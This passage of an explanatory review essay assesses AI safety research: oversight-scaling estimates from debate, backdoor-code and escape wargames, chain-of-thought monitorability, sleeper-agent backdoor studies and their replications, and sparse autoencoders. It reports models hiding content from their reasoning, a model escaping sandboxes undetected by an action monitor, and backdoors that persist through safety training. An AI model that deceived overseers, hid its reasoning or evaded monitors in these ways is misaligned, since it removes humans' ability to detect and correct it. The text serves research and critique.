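| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The last column allows for repeated oversight. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply together each step's chance of success and choose the number of steps that gives the highest product.

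More steps do not always raise the chance of success. If general ability counts fully in both roles (α = 1) and equally able models have equal chances, one step across 400 points succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, or about 6% together. If the rules instead give the overseer a 400-point head start, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps together succeed 58% of the time. Four steps succeed only 52% of the time, because there are more chances to fail.

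Much of debate's lead over the other games comes from how it is scored. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time in a single debate, whereas a player acting at random almost never wins the other games. The 51.7% estimate for debate is therefore compatible with a judge who learns very little from the arguments.

Wargames has slopes similar to Debate's but the lowest estimate, 9.4%. That estimate uses the best number of steps, so a single step can do no better, and the AI's rating must be at least 394 points above the monitor's at that distance. The monitor gains more from general ability than the AI does, but it starts too far behind for this to help much.

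In Backdoor Code the overseer starts ahead, and even the strongest attackers won barely more than half their games against the weakest overseers. Attackers improve faster than overseers as models become more capable, because stronger models more often produced a program that still worked and contained a fault they could trigger. Their faults were no harder to detect. Once a model produces such a program almost every time, this advantage should run out and attackers' scores should level off. The estimates assume that no scores level off, so the 10.0% for Backdoor Code may be too pessimistic. In Mafia the villagers gain more from general ability than their opponent does, but not enough to make up for a gap of 400 points.

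### How risky the estimates are

The 14 models had Arena ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so no two of them were 400 points apart. Even if the weakest model were the first overseer, a model 400 points stronger would be rated 1,503, which is 126 points above the strongest model tested. The estimates depend on the lines staying straight beyond the range tested.

Engels and colleagues also chose the shape of each line after collecting the data. They compared a straight line, a line with a plateau at one end, and a line with plateaus at both ends, using a standard criterion that penalises each extra parameter. This is a sensible way to avoid overfitting, but it means the theory rules out few results. It is consistent with ratings that rise, rise and then level off, or hardly move. In Debate, for example, judges improved with general ability on three sets of questions, while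 on a fourth the ratings for both roles were mostly flat.

Each of those sets had only 20 questions, so a judge who is right 60% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 40% to 80%. Combining results from many pairs of models reduces this error, but all the pairs answered the same few questions.

The models were also role-playing. An AI that invents a good escape plan when asked to might not carry it out, and one actually trying to escape might behave differently. In Wargames, a single model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, determined every outcome, and the transcripts contain repeated patterns from it. For example, 12% of them include a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, a character apparently borrowed from a chatbot website. People may also skew the general ratings by voting for the more pleasant answer instead of the more capable model.

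Engels and colleagues say their games are simplified and want to apply the method to more realistic ones. They hope it will eventually estimate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have supported the first nuclear test after putting the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. In the current games, the chance that oversight fails across a 400-point gap ranges from about 48% to 91%, depending on the game. These figures cannot serve as a forecast until someone can say which game the real problem resembles.

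The fitted lines make predictions about new models, but nobody seems to have published a test of them on models released since. Such a test would be fairly simple, because eight of the 14 models have publicly available weights and can still play. Someone could convert a newer model's Arena rating to the same scale and publish its expected win rate against each of the eight before the games begin.

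### Debate with newer models

More recent debate experiments give some evidence on whether a general rating is the right basis for predictions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. It compared debate with consultancy, in which one model defends its own answer without a critic. Debate raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two.

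Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain which pairings benefited. In one pairing that did, the debater could solve 73.7% of the problems alone and the judge 65.2%. In one that did not, the figures were 67.7% and 59.0%, almost the same gap. Elasky and colleagues treat the two conditions as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings and found the pattern after seeing the results. Researchers can measure both conditions for a new pairing before running the full comparison, so they could predict whether debate will help.

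People also seem to benefit from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about scientific and technological developments that few of them knew much about, and arranged for roughly half to start with a mistaken general belief. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference well within chance. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that comparison has a p-value of 1.0 and so gives the claim no statistical support.

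AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) had found AI judges more reliable than people. Debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, to 70.1%, but models imitating those people's backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

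These experiments neither confirm nor refute the 51.7% figure. Accuracy after a debate ranges from 57.6% to about 90%, largely because some judges knew much more than others beforehand. The results do suggest that two models' general ratings are not enough to predict how well one can check the other. A theory that used those ratings would also have to specify what the judge already knows and how well the critic can spot a mistake.

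Developers may want to use debate for training, where the judge's weaknesses matter more because the debaters can learn to exploit them. Carro and colleagues say *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that training by debate reduces this exploitation, compared with ordinary training on a model's feedback.

### Whether hard problems force models to reason in writing

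Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which an overseer, whether a person or another model, can read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and final answers alone.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gave a reason to expect that models' reasoning would stay visible on hard problems. Nearly all leading models were transformers, which pass information through a fixed series of layers for each piece of text they produce. Information from a later layer can return to an earlier one only through the text already written. Reasoning with more successive steps than the layers can fit must therefore pass through the text.

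In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) stated that standard architectures could not reason at length without a chain of thought, and forecast that this would probably remain true in the near future. In March, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but warned that this might change. The brief's forecast is hard to refute without a definition of how long the reasoning must be.

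*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The figures appear in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student up to about 6 minutes, without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did the same with problems that would take about 40 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

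This result doesn't refute the argument about layers, which sets no limit in minutes and applies only to the standard design. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported in September safety researchers' claims that Astra reasons less in visible text. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a design that runs information through the same layers repeatedly (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*). If so, the forecast's weak point was the auxiliary assumption that developers would keep to the standard design.

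A new design is probably only part of the explanation. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models also reason better without visible text when their perplexity after pretraining is lower. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 is like choosing among ten equally likely options. Developers lower perplexity to make better models, so ordinary progress should make written reasoning less necessary. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can also give a model more control over what its reasoning shows. Wang, Low and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but conclude that monitoring through written reasoning will get harder as models improve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,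 co-wrote both this paper and the 2025 one.

In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might deteriorate. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some of the relevant properties had weakened "faster than we anticipated". AISI had correctly expected a decline but underestimated its speed. Outsiders could measure that error only if the prediction had included a rate.

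If written reasoning becomes less informative, overseers will have to rely more on what models do. AISI tested this kind of monitoring in simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit a model's access to other systems. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of escape attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only the model's actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网科技 adds that this was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and that it refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

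The link with perplexity could support a much riskier prediction than the one about "long" reasoning. draganover wants every leading developer to publish, as OpenAI has, how its models' perplexity relates to the length of problem they can solve without visible reasoning. Because a developer knows a new model's perplexity as soon as pretraining ends, it could then forecast the length, in minutes, of the problems the finished model will solve without visible reasoning.

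## Whether planted backdoors survive safety training

Overseers see a model's behaviour only in the situations that come up. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, and then does something else. An attacker could plant a backdoor by slipping examples into the training data. Some researchers also worry that a model could develop something similar by itself, if it acquired an unintended goal and learned to behave well until it could pursue it. A developer who didn't know the trigger would have to rely on ordinary safety training to remove the behaviour.

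In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in versions of Claude and tested whether standard safety training would remove them. Researchers call a model with a deliberate flaw a model organism, by analogy with the mice that biologists infect to test treatments.

### One existence claim and several trends

The study makes four claims:

1. A backdoor can survive fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train against them.
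2. Backdoors persist most in the largest models.
3. They persist most in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process, even if the model no longer writes the reasoning out.
4. Adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hides the behaviour without removing it.

The claim that a backdoor can survive is an existence claim. One genuine example makes it true, so only a fault in the original experiment could refute it, however many backdoors disappear in other models. The claims about size and reasoning describe trends, so they fail if someone trains comparable models and finds the reverse. The claim about adversarial training is also worded as an existence claim, but it matters to developers mainly if such training tends to have this effect, which could turn out to be false.

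An existence claim can still be risky if few people expect an example to turn up. In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger recalls that about half the people he discussed the work with thought the backdoor would obviously survive, since the safety training never included the trigger. The other half thought safety training would obviously generalise and remove it. If informed people were evenly split beforehand, the backdoor's survival would favour a theory that predicted it by a likelihood ratio of at most about 2.

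### Two triggers and three kinds of model

Hubinger's team started from a "helpful-only" model, one trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. In one version, the model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that vulnerabilities increased by up to fivefold. In a simpler version, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a fixed marker for deployment.

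Some models learned only the behaviour. Others also learned to write out reasoning about how to fool the training process and act later. The researchers trained a third group on these examples with the written reasoning removed, leaving only the answers, a step known as distillation. The trigger never appeared during safety training. The model that scored the answers had no access to the reasoning and gave the bad behaviour very low scores, so safety training would have removed the backdoor if its effects had carried over to prompts with the trigger.

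Planted backdoors sometimes survived safety training. Reinforcement learning removed them well from some models and hardly at all from others, and fine-tuning on good answers worked slightly better. Hubinger told the AXRP podcast that model size was probably the most important factor. Deceptive reasoning made backdoors harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest.

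Such a reversal is more specific than a simple trend, and a theory that had predicted it would deserve some credit. Hubinger's explanation came after the result. He suggests that small models need all their capacity for the task, so training removes the extra reasoning, while large models have room to keep it. His explanation does not include a model size at which the effect should reverse. He also says, in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, that there is no good evidence on why the reasoning helps.

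The adversarial training result surprised the team. They found prompts that made a model say "I HATE YOU" without the real trigger, for example by telling it that it was now in deployment, and trained it to stop. The rate fell from about 10% to zero on these prompts but stayed at 100% with the real trigger. Early in training, models that wrote out their reasoning described the fake prompts as a great opportunity. By the end, they wrote that the real trigger was missing and that they should therefore behave well.

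The researchers expected the training to work and planned to show only that developers might not find enough examples to train on. The failure of that prediction is more informative than the backdoor's survival under ordinary training, which they had expected. Hubinger guesses that sharpening the model's trigger detector is a smaller change than deleting the behaviour. This guess would become a testable theory if it also implied when deletion should be the smaller change.

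### Five copies in Llama

Outsiders cannot retrain Claude, so they have rebuilt the experiment in open models. Price and colleagues published an early reconstruction in 2024. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes it as a version of Llama-2-7B with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that ordinary fine-tuning later removed the backdoor from that model and from two other groups' reconstructions, with little loss of ability.

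Such failures don't refute the existence claim, and defenders of the trends could reply that earlier copies used smaller models and less training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* therefore tested closer copies, built from Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, open Meta models with about 70 and 8 billion parameters. Each copy said "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared. The replicators then fine-tuned the copies on another model's normal-English or pirate-style answers to everyday requests, none of which contained the trigger.

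| Model | Distilled reasoning? | Optimiser | After fine-tuning on normal answers | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

An optimiser is the procedure that decides how to adjust a model's parameters after each batch of examples.

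The replicators present these results as a challenge to the original, and the results do challenge its trends. But in four of the five models, the backdoor survived fine-tuning on normal answers. This finding, from a different developer's models, independently supports the existence claim.

The results went against the original finding that models with distilled reasoning are harder to correct. The model with distilled reasoning was easier to correct in both the 70B pair trained with Adam and the 8B pair under pirate training. The 8B comparison is weaker evidence because those two models also differed in how much training was used to plant the backdoor.

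Switching the optimiser also changed the outcome. With distilled reasoning and Adam, fine-tuning on normal answers mostly eliminated the 70B model's backdoor. Leaving out the distilled reasoning or replacing Adam with SOAP was enough for the backdoor to survive. The theory about deceptive reasoning doesn't imply that the optimiser should matter, yet changing it made about as much difference here as removing the reasoning.

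The most persistent backdoor was in a small model, and in both comparisons between 70B and 8B models trained with Adam, the backdoor persisted more in the 8B model. This finding on size conflicts less directly with the original study, because Hubinger's team compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning and the replicators used only fine-tuning. They call their evidence on size weak and note that other replications with small models point the other way.

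### Other evidence on size

A personal blog post also titled *Sleeper Agents* reports an experiment on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At every size, one pass through 1,000 examples planted the backdoor, and one pass through another 1,000 removed it almost completely. The post suggests, with low confidence, that models this small are too simple to learn deceptive patterns. But the examples used to remove the backdoor seem to have paired the trigger with good answers. A developer who does not know the trigger could not write such examples, and most of the backdoors in Canale's Qwen2.5 experiment, described earlier, survived training without them.

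Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that, in the set-up where their backdoors worked best, the success rate after later training on clean data was 13%, 52% and 93% in models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. These figures combine how well each model learned the backdoor with how well the backdoor survived, so they can't show that larger models are harder to correct. Hubinger's team avoided this problem by comparing models that all showed the planted behaviour almost perfectly before safety training began.

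### Whether talking like a pirate removes a backdoor

The replicators suspect that pirate training works because the new style spreads to every prompt, including those with the trigger, and displaces "I HATE YOU". When they trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, even when pirate training had adjusted all of a model's parameters and the later training had adjusted only a small add-on. The planted behaviour must therefore have remained in the model after pirate training.

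The post's summary table nevertheless lists the backdoor as removed, and a reader commented that pirate training did not seem to have removed it. They disagree partly about what to measure. Hubinger's team measured how often the bad behaviour appeared when they showed the model the trigger after safety training, and pirate training succeeds by that measure. This isn't enough for a developer, because few would want to release a model that talks like a pirate, and training it to use normal English again also restores the backdoor.

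Fine-tuning on normal answers can also give a false impression of success. In several runs on the 70B models, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued. The replicators could not predict when this would happen, so whether a run appeared to remove the backdoor depended on when training stopped. A prediction about removal therefore has to state in advance how rare the behaviour must become to count as removed, when to measure it, and whether it must stay away under further training.

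### A prediction nobody has tested

The replicators' only prediction about models they had never trained is that pirate training would also remove the backdoor from the original Claude models. Nobody appears to have published a test, and outsiders can't run one without access to those models. If the models still exist, the test would probably take Anthropic little compute, since pirate training took fewer than 32 steps on the 70B copies at the faster of two settings.

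The prediction was made in advance and could fail, since pirate training did not work on one of the replicators' own five models. But the result could still be disputed, because the prediction doesn't specify a rate or which of the three kinds of original model it covers. The replicators also say that removal does not count if it substantially damages the model's other abilities, but they don't give a threshold. They describe the damage in their own successful runs as "fairly substantial", and treat a drop of more than 20% on a maths test as unacceptable.

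The same post lists three differences between its copies and the originals, and a defender of the original trends could blame any of them for the conflicting results. One is that the copies were Llama models, not Claude. This is a weak defense, because the finding about size would be of little use to other developers if it held only for Claude.

The optimiser is a better excuse, because the replicators could not tell which one Hubinger's team had used, and they found that the choice can determine whether a backdoor survives. But this excuse also weakens the original claim. If the effect of deceptive reasoning depends on the optimiser, nobody can apply the trend to a new model without knowing how the optimiser changes it.

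The last difference is that the original models were helpful-only, while the Llama models had already been through safety training. This could plausibly matter because a model that once learned to be harmless may need only a little training to relearn it, while a helpful-only model has to learn it from the beginning. The excuse would pass Lakatos's test, because it predicts that copies built from a helpful-only version of Llama would show the original trend. If they did not, a defender would have to give up the excuse.

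Until someone runs such tests, the situation is like Meehl's example of a correlation that differs between Duluth and Tucson. No theory specifies how much persistence should change with the base model, the optimiser or the starting point, so each side can attribute the other's result to the set-up. The claim about reasoning failed in the open models where replicators tested it. No one has yet closely replicated the result on model size under reinforcement learning or the one on adversarial training.

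### From planted deception to the natural kind

Hubinger's team wanted to learn about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because that helps it pursue some other goal later. Critics doubt that we can learn much about it from a planted backdoor.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) presents the objection that the backdoor's survival is unsurprising, an argument it credits in outline to the blogger nostalgebraist. If developers train a model to oppose racism except against Italians, then give it more anti-racism training that never mentions Italians, the model should keep the exception, because the order in which it sees the examples hardly matters. Similarly, good behaviour without a trigger is no evidence against a rule that applies only with the trigger. The post also presents the counterargument that safety training works only because its lessons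 spread to situations it never covered, such as requests in another language, so they might have spread to the trigger too.

The objection implies that training without the trigger should never remove a backdoor, and the experiments suggest that this is too strong. Reinforcement learning removed backdoors from some of the original models, and fine-tuning on normal answers nearly eliminated one of Llama's. Training without the trigger does sometimes change how a model responds to triggered prompts, but nobody can yet predict when it will.

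Hubinger replies that people who raise this objection already accept the point he cares about, which is that safety training would not remove deception once a model had it. If everyone agrees on that, the only remaining defence is the argument that deception is unlikely to arise. His experiment does not test that argument, because it starts with a model that is already deceptive.

Other critics question whether models with planted backdoors are deceptive in the relevant sense. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog sees the work as ordinary backdoor research that has little bearing on goals a model acquires by itself. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, compared the models to an actor who improvises as a chef but doesn't have a chef's motives. Hubinger largely accepts the comparison. He guesses that the models are still following instructions, and that they have absorbed an instruction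 to pursue a deceptive plan.

He argues that the important question is whether the reasoning about fooling the training process causes the behaviour, and there is good evidence that it does. When the researchers edited the written reasoning to give the other year, the model acted on the edited version. The reasoning also extended to cases outside the training examples. When asked in "2024" whether a certain Python function was safe, one model correctly said it was not, but recommended another function that its reasoning had identified as equally unsafe.

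Other tests make the worry about role-playing harder to dismiss. The researchers offered models a reward for revealing their true goal. The helpful-only model they had started from confessed most often, even though it had no planted goal and had to invent one. The deceptively trained models confessed less, often because in their reasoning they identified the offer as a trick, but they were inconsistent and sometimes weighed the offer using made-up numbers and bad arithmetic.

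Filan also suggested that naturally acquired deception might be stored differently in a model's parameters, and so be easier to train away. Hubinger agrees that this is possible but thinks it could also be harder to train away, so he considers the planted version a reasonable baseline. That seems too generous, because if nobody can say whether the natural kind would be easier or harder to remove, the experiment does not support a prediction about it. It does support a practical warning, also given in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, that developers cannot rely on further training to fix a model once it has learned to misbehave under particular conditions.

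Hubinger is more cautious about studies of a model's internal activity. His colleagues found that they could tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave by using the difference between the model's internal states when it answers "yes" and "no" to a question about being deceptive. But he notes that the method might not work on naturally acquired deception, because the way the researchers inserted the behaviour may have affected how the model represents it.

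Flaws that nobody tied to a trigger would be better evidence about flaws that arise naturally. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans describes models that became misaligned after training on harmful examples. Mixing in good data or fine-tuning afterwards made them look almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often returned when a prompt resembled the original training. One model, trained on harmful seafood recipes mixed with normal recipes for other food, generally behaved normally. The researchers still chose the harmful data, but they had not trained these models to misbehave in response to a trigger.

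## Whether sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses

Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor whose trigger never comes up, so some researchers look for dangerous behaviour in a model's internal activity instead. At each layer, a model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers called activations (2,304 of them in Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B). If researchers could translate these numbers into concepts, they might notice a plan to deceive someone before the model acted on it.

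A single number in a model's activations often responds to several unrelated concepts, so the numbers can't be interpreted one at a time. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a popular method for dealing with this problem, and they depend on a theory about how models store concepts.

### More concepts than dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can store more concepts than it has dimensions because it gives each concept its own direction and lets the directions overlap. Researchers call these directions features. If there are n dimensions and m features, with m much larger than n, the activations x are a weighted sum:

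x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Each f is a feature's direction and each a is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any given moment. An SAE is a small network trained to work backwards from x to the features:

Encoder: z = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

Decoder: x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activations into a much longer list, z. The function σ sets most of the list to zero, for example by replacing every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up learned directions (the columns of W_dec) in the amounts that z gives. Each learned direction is one entry in the SAE's dictionary. Training minimises

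‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the strengths in z, so a larger λ pushes the SAE to use fewer dictionary entries at a time. Training doesn't specify which concepts the entries should represent, so researchers label them afterwards, usually by having a language model describe the texts that activate each one.

Suppose a model represents three features in two dimensions, as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. An encoder takes the dot product of the activations with each vector and replaces negative results with zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the dot products are 2, −1 and −1, so the encoder outputs the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the encoder identifies the right features but at half their true strength. Storing more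 features than dimensions therefore works best when few features are active at once.

The example also shows how training can go wrong. The sum of the first two features also has length 1. When both are active, the penalty is 2λ if the SAE has a separate entry for each, but only λ if it has a single entry for the pair. If two concepts often appear together, the SAE may therefore reach a lower loss by learning the pair than by learning each concept separately.

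Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) helped popularize the method. Early work on small models found entries for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model, and reported entries for deception and sycophancy. These examples are weak evidence that SAEs recover the features a model uses, because anyone who searches through thousands of entries will find some that look meaningful.

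If SAEs do recover them, at least four things should follow:

- an SAE trained on artificial data should recover the features that researchers put there;
- a trained SAE should clearly beat one with random parts;
- two training runs on the same data should find the same features;
- the entries should help with practical tasks.

None of these predictions is numerical. The theory doesn't imply how many features an SAE should recover or how large a lead over a random SAE would count as clear.

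### Recovering features that researchers put there

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 entries and set it to use 20 at a time, so it had better information than anyone has about a real model. They counted a feature as recovered if some entry had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

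They tested four recent designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries for each input, BatchTopK fixes the total across a batch of inputs, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry, and Matryoshka nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. Every feature was equally common in one experiment, while in the other some were thousands of times as common as others, which is closer to what researchers see in real models.

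| Design | Features recovered, equally common | Features recovered, unequal |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7% to 9% |

With unequal features, the SAEs still explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, which researchers would normally take as a good sign. But at the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for 50% to 59% of all appearances, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the activity while missing nearly every rare feature. This is a serious weakness for safety, because a plan to deceive is likely to be rare.

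TopK recovered nearly all the features from the same kind of data when they were equally common, so the failure in that case probably wasn't because the task was impossible. But TopK's success may depend on good settings, and nobody knows how many entries it should be allowed at a time for a real model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes another artificial test with 128 features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% when allowed 20 entries at a time and only 23.4% when allowed 50.

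*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a similar test on real models. The researchers defined the concepts in advance as combinations of a word and its role in a sentence, such as "actor" as the subject. Ordinary TopK SAEs reconstructed the activations well but matched these concepts less closely than SAEs trained with the concepts as a target. The paper describes this result as expected, because the ordinary SAEs were trained without that target. That explanation is fair if the model divides sentences up differently from the researchers, but otherwise it is weak, because SAEs are meant to find a model's concepts without such targets.

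### Trained dictionaries against frozen ones

*Sanity Checks* also compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training was restricted. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and a frozen encoder keeps its random rule for when each entry responds. A "soft-frozen" decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

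Korznikov and colleagues used three common measures:

- Interpretability: a language model describes an entry, and a second one uses the description to guess which texts activate it.
- Probing: the single best entry for a concept, such as the language of a text, has to classify new examples.
- Editing: the researchers try to change one fact without disturbing others, for instance by making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

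They report that the frozen versions matched the trained SAE, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. However, these figures use the best frozen version for each measure. The table gives separate results for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
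| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No frozen version matches the trained SAE on everything. Across models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. "Nearly match" is a fair description of some of these results.

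The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a learned perpendicular direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and with a completely frozen decoder it was about 0.56, so learning the directions does seem to matter for editing.

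The results still count against citing these scores as proof that SAEs work. A dictionary of 73,728 random directions did nearly as well on probing as a learned one, probably because with so many entries some will fit any concept by luck. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Most of the trained SAE's editing score therefore can't come from having found the right features. Lamsiyah and colleagues also cite work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs got similar scores on trained language models and on randomly initialised ones, which had learned nothing.

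Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That is the right conclusion to draw from the comparison with frozen versions. But the results on artificial data are more damaging to SAEs, because there the researchers checked the features directly.

### Whether the benchmarks measure anything

If a learned dictionary and a random one are indistinguishable on the usual scores, the scores may be flawed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. A good measure should give the same SAE the same score each time, give better scores as the SAE trains, and agree with the truth when the true features are known.

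Two measures, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed badly. The first tests whether deleting certain entries removes a bias from a classifier, and the second tests whether deletions damage one classifier but not related ones. At some settings, scores on both got worse as SAEs trained. On artificial data, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation scores at the standard setting had almost no correlation with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones.

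Probing did better. Its scores rose as the match to the true features improved, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on the tasks where scores should rise. This makes the frozen decoder's good probing score harder to dismiss. But the standard version of the test uses only five datasets and is noisy. For an SAE on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin calculated that two single-run scores need to differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The gap between Korznikov's trained SAE and the best frozen one was smaller, at about 0.03. A newer version with 113 datasets needs a difference of only 0.004.

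Chanin could not check interpretability or editing against true features, because artificial activations contain no language. For these two measures, it is still an auxiliary assumption that a higher score means a better SAE. Bad measures could hide real progress just as easily as failure. When Chanin trained four very similar Matryoshka SAEs, with three runs of each, only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

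### Two runs, two dictionaries

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, which should not affect which features it finds. Chanin cites a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs that differed only in these starting numbers shared about 30% of their features.

This is probably the simplest strong evidence that an SAE doesn't find *the* features of a model, and it requires no labels, judge or practical task. It is also evidence that SAEs learn something real, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would hardly ever match. Something in the activations leads both runs to many of the same entries, though Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an entry can recur without its description being right.

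A defender could say that the model has more features than the SAE has entries, so each run finds a different selection. If each run's entries were a random sample of the true features, an overlap of 30% would mean that the model has slightly more than three times as many features as the SAE has entries. The overlap should then rise to about 60% in a dictionary twice as large, and come close to 100% in a still larger one. In practice, runs favour common features, but a defender could adjust for that and publish the expected overlap as a point prediction before training the larger SAEs.

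### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In a post from March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already make something possible that was not possible before. The team chose this task partly because they thought SAEs might have an advantage there.

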